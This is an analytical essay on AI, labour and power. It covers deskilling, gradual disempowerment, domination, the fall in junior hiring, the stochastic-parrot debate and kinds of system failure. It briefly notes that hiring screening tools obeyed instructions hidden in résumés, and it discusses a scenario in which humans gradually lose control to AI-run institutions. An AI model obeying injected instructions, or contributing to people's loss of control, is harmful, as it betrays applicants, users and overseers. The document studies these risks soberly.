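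The distinction between harms from machines and harms from their ownership is hard to apply. Marx attributes factory discipline partly to the uniform motion of the machines, which workers would have to keep up with even if they owned the mill. He also describes the factory code, a list of fines that the owner drew up as he pleased. Only this second complaint is clearly about ownership, because worker-owners could have written a different code.

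A century later, Braverman extended the argument to modern industry and the office in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. He argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution. They learn how workers do a job, turn that knowledge into procedures, and instruct the workers to follow them. The workers lose the knowledge that made them hard to replace, which is usually called deskilling. A hiring chatbot could deskill recruiters if a vendor writes their judgement into a rubric and leaves them to approve a ranking.

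Critics reply that employers want profit, and that controlling workers is only one way to get it. Giving workers more skill and autonomy is sometimes another. This is a problem for the claim that deskilling is a general law. If the theory also treats rising skill as a strategy of capital, no finding about skill can be evidence against it. Deskilling is a better hypothesis about a particular job than about capitalism as a whole. Adler, in *Marx machines and skill*, reports that Marx's own work supports two readings, one in which deskilling helps to divide society into two classes and one in which the pattern is more complex.

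The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli applies the tradition to AI in *The Eye of the Master* (2023). He argues that AI codifies the way people have organised their work, and that it owes less to imitating the brain than histories of AI usually suggest. One of his examples is Charles Babbage, who designed calculating engines to take over work that human computers had already divided into simple steps. His account concerns where the machine's abilities come from, but it does not establish who gains from a given machine, since a cooperative could also codify its members' work and share the proceeds.

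Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, locates more of the politics in the technology itself. He argues that technical things can embody forms of power and authority in two ways. First, the design or arrangement of a device can settle a dispute within a community. His best-known example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which supposedly kept buses, and therefore poor people, away from the beaches. *you say tomato and i say oppression* (2006), a blog post about the paper, relays objections to that story, including that buses in the 1920s were lower than it assumes and that other bridges in New York are equally low. A less disputed example is Cyrus McCormick's moulding machines, which did a worse job than the skilled men they replaced but rid his factory of workers who largely supported the union. Second, Winner argues that some technologies require particular political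 relationships, or at least suit them strongly.

Winner's tomato harvester is a better guide to AI because the example does not depend on anyone's motives. The machine favoured large growers, although two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that its developers had not aimed for this. Leaving an appeal button out of a hiring tool could likewise settle a dispute between an employer and applicants, even if the designer never thought about it. Claims of Winner's second kind need more proof. An example is the claim that large models cost so much to train that a few companies must control them. When developers publish their models' weights, they weaken this claim about the use of models, though not about training.

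### Large models as social technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare models with markets, bureaucracies and print. A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a bureaucratic category compresses many different lives into one label. Both lose information but let strangers coordinate. A large model does something similar with text and images. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers. Co-author Cosma Shalizi (writing as CRS, 2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass between minds, as writing and printing did.

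The comparison raises the question of who gains. Writers and publishers need each other, but each earns more when the other takes a smaller share. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to intensify this conflict, because a few owners can process nearly everything that others have written. They also expect models to be less accurate in rare situations than in common ones. A hiring chatbot might then misjudge an applicant with an unusual career, much as an official misjudges a case that fits none of the boxes on a form. Libel law, deposit insurance and peer review eventually limited the damage from earlier technologies, but only because people worked for a long time to establish them.

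Farrell and colleagues also deny that large models are intelligent agents or that larger ones will become so. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see them as self-motivated agents in the making. This claim looks harder to defend now that companies use models to carry out long tasks with little supervision, but their social thesis doesn't depend on it, since a bureaucracy is a social technology even though its officials are agents.

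### Gradual disempowerment

Some AI safety researchers also make a structural argument. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through votes, strikes and purchases, but mostly because these institutions need people. Firms need workers, and they sell mostly to people who earned their money by working. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

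If AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for nearly all of that work, wages shrink as a share of income and taxes come increasingly from AI profits. The state then has less reason to educate its citizens or to fear a strike. If it also automates its police and army, it no longer depends on officers who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Redistribution would replace the lost wages but would not restore the lost leverage, because citizens would depend on the state for income and have little it needed in return. All of this could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying anyone.

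The step from dependence to responsiveness is the weakest in the argument. Norway was already a democracy when it became a large oil exporter, and it stayed democratic. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work and still have great influence at elections. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that need everyone else, and that Norway's institutions took shape before the oil. That reply is fair, but it implies that institutions built early enough might keep states responsive. The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace most human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as their shared assumption.

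The argument resembles Marx's in that people lose power when others can do without them. For Marx, the mill owner gained what the weaver lost, but Kulveit and colleagues allow that the owners might eventually lose control as well.

### A schedule that nobody explains

Kulveit and colleagues rely on two different accounts of harm. They call a social system aligned when it gives people what they want, but they also count it as an enormous loss if people live comfortably without being able to direct the economy.

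On the counterfactual account, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On the relational account, being subject to another's arbitrary power is itself a harm. The relational account draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls such subjection domination. Pettit holds that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

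In a hypothetical case, a shop worker earns $20 an hour for 30 hours a week. Her manager used to write the schedule, but now software writes it, and nobody in the shop can explain it or change it. She still earns $600 a week, but that doesn't rule out harm by the employer on the counterfactual account. If her shifts move to the evening and childcare costs her $60 a week, she is $60 a week worse off. The two accounts can lead to different conclusions when the details of the case change.

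| What the software changes | Counterfactual account | Relational account |
|---|---|---|
| Same shifts as before, but she can no longer ask for a reason or a change | No harm | Harm, because she has lost recourse |
| Worse shifts, under published rules that staff agreed and can challenge | Harm | No domination |
| Better shifts, with no reasons and no appeal | Benefit | Harm, if she could appeal before |
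| Same shifts, and the old manager never listened either | No harm | Domination before and after, so the software adds none |

The last case matters because critics often compare software with an imaginary good manager. A manager who gives the best shifts to his friends also has arbitrary power, and having software apply a published rule to everyone could reduce that power. The employer dominates her if head office can change the settings at will, and the vendor might too, but the software does not. Which of them is responsible for the result is a separate question.

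A defender of the counterfactual account can explain much of this. Suppose the new system creates a one-in-ten chance each week that she loses a $150 shift without warning. Her expected loss is $15 a week, so she is worse off in the ordinary sense. Domination then seems to add something only when interference is very unlikely. Pettit answers that interference may be unlikely because she has learned to please. If she never refuses a late shift or reports a safety problem, her hours may stay steady, but a comparison of hours would not show what she gives up to keep them steady.

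The relational account has its own difficulty, because almost anyone could interfere with someone else. Neighbours, for example, could gang up on one of their number. Pettit limits domination to power that the affected person cannot effectively control, but control comes in degrees, and philosophers disagree about how much is enough. In the schedule case, one can at least ask whether the employer must give reasons, whether the worker can contest them before someone with authority, and whether she could afford to leave.

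Counterfactual comparisons can miss obvious harm. For example, a faulty tool may reject a qualified nurse whom a prejudiced recruiter would have rejected anyway. She is no worse off because of the tool, so a simple counterfactual account implausibly implies that it did not harm her. The result also depends on the comparison, since the same tool may harm her compared with a fair interview but benefit her compared with the recruiter. Any assessment should therefore record lost money and lost recourse separately. An employer who has left pay unchanged has addressed only the first.

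People might also act differently when they cannot tell how power over them is used. Suppose an online platform ranks its freelancers by a secret formula. A freelancer who depends on the platform for her income might accept every job and never dispute a bill, in case doing otherwise lowers her rank, while one with other clients could leave. Researchers could test this by showing the formula to a random half of the freelancers. If both halves then refused jobs and disputed bills equally often, the secrecy would have had little effect on their behavior.

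### Young workers and entry-level jobs

Payroll records cover millions of people but contain little about how employers treat them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from ADP, a US payroll company, for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take on or speed up the tasks in each job. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, while employment in the other three rose by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been had it grown as fast as in the other three.

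Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Base pay barely diverged. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, and was absent where they mostly use it as an aid.

Experienced workers have kept their jobs while beginners can't get hired, which is nearly the reverse of what happened when the ribbon loom let an untrained boy replace a skilled weaver. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for knowledge people learn from books and complements knowledge they gain in practice. If so, experienced workers might even gain bargaining power for a time. Base pay has held steady, so there is little sign of a shift in bargaining power either way, but the figures leave out bonuses, overtime and equity.

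Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these findings as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap, and several of their own checks support that caution. Among young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed groups is about 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 when they control for the share of graduates in each occupation. That adjustment may remove the effect of another cause, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, or it may remove part of AI's own effect, since AI seems best at what colleges teach. Exposed jobs had also boomed in 2020 and were already losing ground before ChatGPT, although by late 2022 they had only returned to their earlier position, and the decline then continued. From 2022 to 2024, a national survey shows a gap of about 2 points between the same two groups, compared with 13 in the ADP data, and the survey's margin of error includes zero.

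Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains more of the fall in junior hiring than AI does. They used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two measures. When each measure is considered alone, an increase of two standard deviations predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the model includes both measures, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and often becomes indistinguishable from zero.

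Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, and still found a gap of about 15 points. When they followed the rival method as closely as they could on the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of junior hires. The disagreement seems to come mainly from the data. One team identifies juniors by age in payroll records, while the other identifies them by role in online career profiles.

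Remote work and AI may also have worked together to reduce junior hiring. The newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* accepts that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, but argues that remote work put routine office tasks into a form machines could read. On that view, a statistical model that holds remote work constant removes part of the path by which AI came to affect hiring, and there may be no good way to divide the decline between the two causes.

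Remote work itself changes relations between people. Lambert and Schindler think that it makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning from colleagues. If they are right, critics have a case for blaming the organisation of work, but not AI. A day in the office with a mentor would help with problems caused by remote work but do little about those caused by AI.

### Which claims can be tested

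Evidence can usually count against a claim about power when the claim names a specific relation. Sceptics complain that claims about power fit any evidence, and this is true of some, such as the version of the deskilling thesis for which both lost and gained skill count as support.

An experiment could test the shop worker's case. A chain randomly assigns 60 shops to three groups of 20. In the first group, managers write the schedule. In the second, software writes it and nobody can change it. In the third, the same software writes it, but managers can change shifts if they give reasons. Staffing and pay stay the same, and researchers measure how often requests for a different shift succeed. Suppose the success rates are 60%, 20% and 55%. Workers in the second group would then have lost most of their recourse, and letting managers overrule the software would restore 35 of the 40 lost percentage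 points. The fault would lie mainly in the chain's rule against changes and only slightly in the scheduling algorithm. If the second group's rate were 59% instead, the critic would be wrong about these shops, at least on shift requests.

Effects on bargaining power take longer to appear. Researchers can compare workplaces that adopt a tool early with similar ones that adopt it late, and record how long newcomers take to learn the job and how much more experienced workers earn than newcomers. Adoption is seldom random, so a difference in pay may arise because struggling firms both buy the tool and hold down wages. Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer's argument about AI and wages needs evidence of this kind. To study automation by the state, researchers can track disputed decisions before and after it is introduced, and record who had to supply the proof and how often an official reversed the result.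 To study how people judge expert advice, they can give some laypeople a chatbot, plant errors in an expert's opinion, and compare how well people with and without the chatbot catch the errors without rejecting sound advice.

Disempowerment on the scale of a civilisation is much harder to test. Kulveit and colleagues propose to track labour's share of GDP, AI's share as a separate category, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how much they contribute to drafting laws. Some of these figures would require new accounting conventions, because the income from an AI system now goes to a company and counts as a return on capital. A fall in labour's share would show only that people's economic position had weakened. To test the political step, researchers would have to find out whether governments heed citizens less when they depend less on citizens' work and taxes. They could perhaps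 do this by following states whose resource income rises or falls with world prices. No one can check in advance whether the loss would be irreversible.

The shop experiment would not answer whether domination is bad in itself, because that is a moral question. Someone who thinks only income and comfort matter could accept every figure and still see no harm in the shops where nobody can change the schedule. To change her mind, a critic would have to argue from cases, as Pettit does with the kindly master.

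## How far social criticism depends on what models can do

Software that writes a shop's schedule can take away a worker's say over her shifts even if it schedules badly, but other criticisms of AI depend on how well models perform. For example, a critic who warns that a law firm will dismiss its junior staff has to assume that a model can do their work. Many critics instead argue that language models cannot do skilled work, that companies pretend they can, and that the damage comes from people who believe the companies.

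### The deflationary argument

The best-known versions of this deflationary view come from the linguist Emily Bender. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) define a language model as a system that learns to predict a piece of text from the text around it. They conclude that such models do not understand language and succeed only at tasks they can approach by manipulating linguistic form (words and their order, but not what the words refer to). They call a system that strings words together by probability in this way a "stochastic parrot".

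Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna turned the point against the industry in their book *The AI Con* (2025). According to a critical essay in The Philosophical Salon, they treat the whole AI industry as a fraud and propose to call language models "synthetic text extruding machines". The argument has four steps:

1. Language models only predict the next token.
2. A system that only does this cannot understand what it writes, so nobody can rely on it for skilled work.
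3. Claims that it can do such work are therefore a sales pitch.
4. The harm comes from people who believe the pitch, such as managers who replace their staff.

Much of what Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 does not depend on what models can do. They objected, for example, to undocumented training data and to the energy that large models use, which is the same whether or not the models understand language. One training procedure they cite, which included an automated search for the best network design, emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 57 times what an average person causes in a year.

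### Predicting the next token

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the weights so that the token that came next in an existing text gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. Developers minimise the average penalty over an enormous amount of text.

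This objective does not determine what computation the model learns. Suppose a model had to complete multiplications of two ten-digit numbers. There are about 80 billion billion such pairs, and the largest model Bender and colleagues list had about 1.6 trillion parameters, too few to store all the answers. A model of that size that nearly always produced the right digits would have to do something equivalent to multiplying, and would still be predicting the next token.

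Researchers need testing and interpretability to determine whether a real model multiplies or relies on a shortcut. The training objective does affect model behavior, as GPT-4's trouble with the number 29 shows. Evaluators can use such effects to decide where to look for errors, but the effects do not limit what a model can learn.

Companies also keep training their models after this stage. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes two further steps. Instruction tuning teaches a model to carry out requests. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give answers that score well, for instance because they are accurate or users like them. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has had only the first stage of training. When Piper asked it who was president in 1880, it treated her question as the beginning of a sentence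 and continued with invented history.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-2 is also far smaller than a current chatbot. A better test would compare one large model before and after the later training. Piper also asks how a system that can only produce the most likely next token could write deliberately surprising text on request. But a request for surprising text makes surprising text the likely continuation, so a good enough predictor could write it.

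One of Piper's readers objected that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of training, that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that a model already contains nearly all its information after the first stage. The reader is right that a chatbot still produces its answer one token at a time, and Piper is right that developers no longer reward it only for matching existing text, but neither point establishes what a model can or cannot do.

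Some writers answer the parrot argument by comparing models with people. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk suggests that human comprehension may also depend on pattern-matching. This removes one reason to think that prediction excludes intelligence, but it is not evidence that any particular model is intelligent. Mounk also says that nobody is close to understanding how the human mind works.

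### Understanding and performing

The claim that prediction excludes understanding rests on a 2020 argument by Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller. They argued that text contains only form, so a system that learns from text alone cannot learn what the words refer to. They imagined an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate their replies. The octopus manages small talk, but when one islander meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer. *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (Offert and Dhaliwal, 2025) traces the octopus to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules.

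The octopus story contains a prediction about behaviour as well as a claim about meaning. The prediction has held up poorly, since chatbots now give sensible answers to requests of this kind. A defender can reply that the answers come from people who knew about bears and wrote about them. That reply is coherent, but it means that no result could count against the claim about meaning. Kagan-Kans (2026) makes much the same objection in *The left is missing out on AI*, arguing that no improvement in performance could count against Bender because she says that a language model cannot learn meaning "in principle".

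A claim that is compatible with any level of performance cannot be used to predict which jobs are safe. For example, a translation agency needs translations that its customers accept, and it can buy them from a system that understands nothing. Bender and colleagues' phrase about tasks that a system can approach by manipulating form doesn't help with this prediction either, because nobody knows in advance how many tasks it covers. If it covers most office work, office jobs could be at risk even if "parrot" is an accurate description of the system.

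A more modest version of the argument predicts that systems trained mostly on text will fail more often in situations unlike anything in that text. An evaluator can test this with unusual cases, and the result would help a hospital or a court decide whether to rely on the system.

### What models could do by 2026

Bender went much further in a lecture in November 2024. According to The Philosophical Salon, she said that a language model's correct answers are correct by pure chance and that one might as well consult a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is false. In the hiring study, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better of two unequal résumés 96% of the time on average, while random guessing would average 50%. Bender may have meant that true answers are accidental because nothing in the process is aimed at truth. That is also hard to defend, because developers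 now reward accurate answers.

By 2026, models were also doing work that takes many steps. Piper asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to install GPT-2 on her laptop, and it did so within five minutes. Meanwhile, she was using it to modify a video game, and when the game crashed, it found her screenshot of the error message, identified the fault and fixed it. Kevin Courtney, a former joint general secretary of Britain's National Education Union, cites a mathematical result from May 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that the best arrangements resembled square grids, but an OpenAI model found a new family of arrangements with more such pairs. Mathematical results are a good test of the parrot argument because other people can check them without trusting the company.

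None of this shows that models are reliable enough to work alone. Hiring models abstained on many pairs of closely matched candidates, and screening tools followed instructions hidden in résumés. The reader who disputed Piper's account of prediction had asked a Claude model to add a feature to a program, and spent so long tracking down subtle bugs that the tool saved no time. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), an interview with Jon Bateman recorded for the Carnegie Endowment, the technology journalist Brian Merchant accepts that AI can write decent routine code but says people still have to check it. He also wonders whether 96% accuracy is acceptable for most tasks.

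How reliably a model completes a task depends partly on how many steps the task has. If a model gets each step right 96% of the time and any error ruins the result, it completes a 20-step task only about 44% of the time. If it detects and corrects three quarters of its errors, its accuracy per step rises to 99%, and it completes about 82% of such tasks. Two people who use the same model can therefore come to opposite conclusions about its reliability if one gives it longer tasks or work in which errors are harder to spot.

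Offert and Dhaliwal criticise the habit of discrediting a model with a single bad output. Image generators used to draw hands with too many fingers, and critics built whole arguments on this. Developers then fixed the fault, which all but invalidated the arguments. A model's output varies even for the same prompt, so one failure is weak evidence of how often it fails. A critic who tries 50 prompts on a system that fails 2% of the time has a 64% chance of finding at least one failure to write about. The same caution applies to the game and the geometry problem, since people seldom publish failed attempts.

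Forecasts that models would soon stop improving have been no more accurate. Kagan-Kans quotes the magazine *N+1*, which wrote in the autumn of 2025 that progress was already slowing and would stall. Within weeks, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a stronger model. The general claim that language models cannot do skilled work is no longer tenable, although it may still be true of any particular job.

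### Sales pitches and products that fail

Companies that sell AI have a reason to exaggerate, and some have a poor record. The policy analyst Matt Bruenig, whom Kagan-Kans interviewed, points out that the technology industry spent much of the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, which he considers useless for production. Both are good reasons to test the companies' claims, but the claims can still be true. Large investments in AI are weak evidence that they are, since investors can be wrong.

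*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, makes a better case for suspicion. They argue that people debating AI policy too often assume that deployed systems work, and then look for harm only in bias or misuse. Many systems fail. Some are built to do the impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others have design faults, break down when conditions differ from those in testing, or never had the abilities the vendor advertised. Raji and colleagues draw this conclusion from cases, so they need no theory of language or understanding, but they also cannot show that an untested system will fail.

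Bender and Hanna run into trouble by combining the claim that AI does not work with evidence that it takes people's jobs. The essay in The Philosophical Salon lists harms that they document, including translators and illustrators who lost commissions and film studios that replaced concept artists with an image generator. Its author considers the two claims incompatible, because nobody would want output that was truly garbage. But both can be true, since a manager may replace a translator with poor software because he wrongly believes it is as good, or because he knows it is worse and values the saving more. Only the second reason can last once he has seen the results. Bateman makes a similar point to Merchant when he suggests that, if AI were mainly an excuse for layoffs, the trend would die out fairly quickly. How long the harm lasts therefore depends on what the software can do, even where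 the harm would have begun regardless.

Critics can also make the opposite mistake and believe a technology can do more than it can. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the sellers' account of a technology. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) welcomes most of the growing literature on the problems of technology and objects to only part of it. Offert and Dhaliwal explain that such critics need alarming developments to write about, and companies are happy to look powerful. Suppose a vendor claims that its interview software can read an applicant's personality from her face, and a critic warns that employers will soon know applicants' innermost thoughts. If the software doesn't work, the critic has advertised it and missed the more likely harm, which is that employers will reject people because of a meaningless score.

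Vinsel later extended the complaint to critics' choice of subjects. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he says that academics who deplore the harms of technology tend to study fashionable inventions that few people use yet, and neglect those doing damage now. That was a fair criticism of much early writing about chatbots, but it applies less now that employers have adopted them. He would presumably want critics to study cases like Robodebt.

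### A quarrel on the left

These questions became a political argument in February 2026, when the AI newsletter Transformer published Kagan-Kans's article. He argues that much of the American intellectual left has adopted the autocomplete view and therefore ignores a technology that could affect billions of people. He quotes four left-leaning magazines that describe chatbots as mere predictors or rearrangers of text, and compares them with people who deny climate change because carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. The figure is correct but does not show that the gas is harmless. In both cases, he says, people mistake a description of a mechanism for proof that its effects are small.

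The analogy counters the inference from "it predicts the next token" to "it does not matter", but it does not show that AI matters as much as the climate. That would require evidence about AI's effects. Kagan-Kans also expects political harm, because a left that believes AI is a bubble has no reason to prepare laws or protections for workers and can simply wait for it to burst. He says this criticism does not apply to many politicians, including Bernie Sanders.

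*Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, a reply published soon afterwards, measures success by public opinion and law. Polls routinely find Americans more concerned than enthusiastic about AI. Majorities have supported laws to restrain it in states such as New York, Colorado and California, and local coalitions have stopped data centres. Many people cheered the 2023 strikes by screenwriters and actors, which were partly meant to stop executives from using AI to undermine their jobs. The reply attributes much of this to left-liberal criticism of AI's effects on labour, energy use and artists' rights.

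Later events support part of this account. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* cites a count of 75 data-centre projects, worth $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. It is less clear that the left deserves the credit. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes alliances that cross party lines and divisions within each party. In New York, the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres, a centrist governor and a progressive state senator worked together despite their different approaches to AI.

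The two sides are largely arguing about different things. Kagan-Kans says that left-wing intellectuals are wrong about the technology, and the reply is that left-wing campaigns are popular. Both can be true, because people can oppose a data centre without any opinion on whether a model understands English. Catherine Bracy, who leads the advocacy group TechEquity, makes a similar point in *The Critics are Right*. She thinks that whether AI is about to match human intelligence makes no political difference, because AI is already changing society. But she sides mostly with Kagan-Kans, since she thinks a movement that considers AI fake or trivial will struggle to tell people what is at stake for them. She attributes the left's popularity on the issue largely to the industry's bad conduct.

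Courtney shows that a socialist can drop the claim that models are mere parrots and still criticize capital. He thinks models are creative and progress has been dramatic, and he expects owners to use models to cut costs, watch people and put many out of work. For him, capable AI strengthens the case for social ownership. Better models would not undermine this position, but someone who holds it would have to revise the forecast of unemployment if progress stopped.

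### When errors are useful

In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer object from further left to criticism that focuses on deflating AI hype. Calling a tool hype is a technical claim, that it cannot do what its seller promises. Blix and Glimmer agree that there is plenty of hype, but they consider it largely beside the point. They argue that hardly any problem would be solved if every exaggeration disappeared, and they want critics to ask whose political project a tool serves.

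One of their examples is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which they say uses AI to find and cancel the visas of non-citizens whose speech conflicts with American foreign policy. Errors could help such a programme. Suppose, hypothetically, that software scans a million people, 1,000 of whom have said something the government wants to punish. It flags 900 of them and 5% of everyone else, or 49,950 people, so more than 98% of the flags are wrong. An engineer would reject the tool, but an official who wants many deportations and a frightened public might be satisfied with it, because nobody can be sure of being safe.

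The argument is limited because, although errors can spread fear, software can suppress a particular opinion only if it performs better than chance or people believe it does. With the same figures, a person who speaks out has a 90% chance of being flagged and one who keeps quiet has a 5% chance, so silence is a sensible precaution. If the software flagged 5% of both groups, silence would protect nobody. People might still censor themselves because they believed the tool worked, but they would have less reason to once they learned how it chose.

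Blix and Glimmer also have to show that officials want the errors and are not merely careless about them. They propose a good test: whether the government corrects a mistake once it knows about it. Agents who came to arrest Mahmoud Khalil over a cancelled student visa learned that he was a permanent resident and arrested him anyway. The government also deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia illegally and was refusing to bring him back when Blix and Glimmer wrote. These cases are evidence of at least indifference to error. They are weaker evidence about software, because nothing in Blix and Glimmer's account of either case depends on what a model did.

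Blix and Glimmer's policing example is facial recognition, which misidentifies Black people more often than white people. They cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), although that study tested whether software could identify a person's gender from a photograph, not whether it could match faces. Later tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did find that many algorithms matched the wrong faces much more often for some racial groups than for others. Blix and Glimmer argue that such errors intimidate people because they are predictable for a group but not for any one person, and that the errors also let the police blame the algorithm. They add that even a perfect system would help a racist police force do its work.

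In their discussion of propaganda, Blix and Glimmer say that models can never distinguish truth from falsehood, and that this makes them ideal for people who do not care about the difference. The deflationary premise that models can never do this is a technical claim about all future models, of the kind they elsewhere call a distraction. Their conclusion does not need it, because a propagandist can tell an accurate model to write lies, and a better model will probably write more persuasive ones.

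The wage argument is their strongest. An announcement that AI will soon do a job appeals to investors but threatens the people who have that job, and the threat can hold down wages before any software has replaced anyone. The software need not be as good as the worker, either, because customers often accept lower quality at a lower price, as they do with furniture and clothes. Merchant gives a parallel from the early nineteenth century, when English hosiers used wide frames to make stockings from pieces of cloth stitched together, which fell apart sooner than stockings knitted in one piece. The frames were no great technical advance, but less skilled people could work them, and the stockings were cheap.

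Mediocre software is enough for this argument to hold. Suppose a translation agency charges $100 for a careful job that takes a translator two hours at $40 an hour, so it earns $20. If it instead charged $70 for a machine draft that costs $1 and takes the translator 45 minutes to check at the same rate, it would earn $39. The translator would have to accept $30.50 an hour to make the careful job equally profitable. But if checking the draft took more than about an hour and a quarter, the agency would earn less from it than from the careful job. Threatening to switch could then lower wages only as long as translators believed the threat.

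Blix and Glimmer infer a fall in wages from the arrival of a substitute, but how far wages fall, and sometimes whether they fall or rise, also depends on how many more translations customers order at the lower price. Each cheap job takes 45 minutes of the translator's time instead of two hours, so customers would have to order about 2.7 times as many translations to keep her fully employed, which might happen in some markets.

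### Sorting the claims

Much of the confusion in these disputes disappears once critics state what level of capability their claims require. The table sorts some common claims by how improvements in models would affect them.

| What the claim needs | Examples | Effect of better models |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | A firm can do without most of its junior staff; a state no longer needs its citizens' work | The claim becomes stronger |
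| Low capability | Police arrest people whom software has misidentified; officials act on a chatbot's false advice | The claim becomes weaker |
| Neither | Developers used artists' work without consent; a person cannot appeal against a decision | The claim stays the same |

Bender and Hanna can consistently make claims of all three kinds, as long as they don't say that AI cannot do a task and also that it will soon do the same task well. The wage argument falls between the first two rows because it assumes software whose output is good enough to be worth checking but not good enough to use unchecked.

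The criticism that junior lawyers will lose their bargaining power because a model can replace them depends on the model being highly capable. Suppose a firm employs 100 junior lawyers to draft contracts. If a lawyer has to check every draft the model writes, and checking takes 40% as long as writing, the firm still needs 40 of them. If the model is so reliable that the firm checks only one draft in ten, it needs four. The criticism therefore depends more on whether the firm can safely leave most contracts unread than on whether the model can write a good one. Evidence that firms with several years' experience of such models still check every draft, or have hired their juniors back, would overturn it. Payroll data showing that firms hired fewer young workers cannot settle the question unless it also shows why.

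The criticism that facial recognition leads to false arrests depends on the software making mistakes. Suppose the police compare a photograph from a crime scene with a database of a million innocent people, and the software wrongly matches one face in 100,000. Each search will produce ten innocent suspects on average. If the error rate falls to one in 100 million, only one innocent suspect will turn up in every 100 searches on average. If a test on blurred photographs from real cases found a rate this low for every racial group, little of the complaint about misidentification would remain. The test would not answer the objection that the police can now find out who attended a demonstration. That objection depends on the software working, so greater accuracy makes it more serious.

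An illustrator's complaint about consent doesn't depend on what a model can do. Suppose a company copied her pictures to train an image generator without asking her. She has the same objection whether or not the generator draws hands correctly. Her complaint would fail if training records showed that the company didn't use her pictures, or if she had licensed them by contract. Someone could also argue that learning from published pictures needs no permission, but that is a legal and moral question that testing the generator can't settle. If she also complains of lost income, she does need evidence of what the generator can do. Merchant reports that illustrators have lost the most work on pictures for companies' internal use, where a client will accept something 60 or 70% as good.

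## Harm without a model failure, and model failure without harm

Whether a better model would prevent a harm depends on what went wrong. More accurate facial recognition would mean fewer false arrests, but Robodebt harmed people even though its arithmetic was correct. People use "failure" to mean several different things.

### What counts as a failure

A component fails when it departs from its specification, the statement of what it should do. A risk score that correctly forecasts patients' medical bills has not failed if the hospital asked for a forecast of bills, but it may have failed badly if the hospital asked for a list of its sickest patients.

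A wrong output is the simplest fault. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode, which was supposed to recognise people on the road, failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and struck and killed her.

Sometimes a component meets its specification, but the specification is wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the engines at touchdown. Sensors in the legs signalled contact with the ground, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but nobody included it in the software's requirements. The software treated a false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

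Parts with sensible specifications can also be unsafe in combination. A car-rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The devices worked as specified, but they disabled cars that were being carried on ferries, and the ferries stood idle until tow trucks removed the cars.

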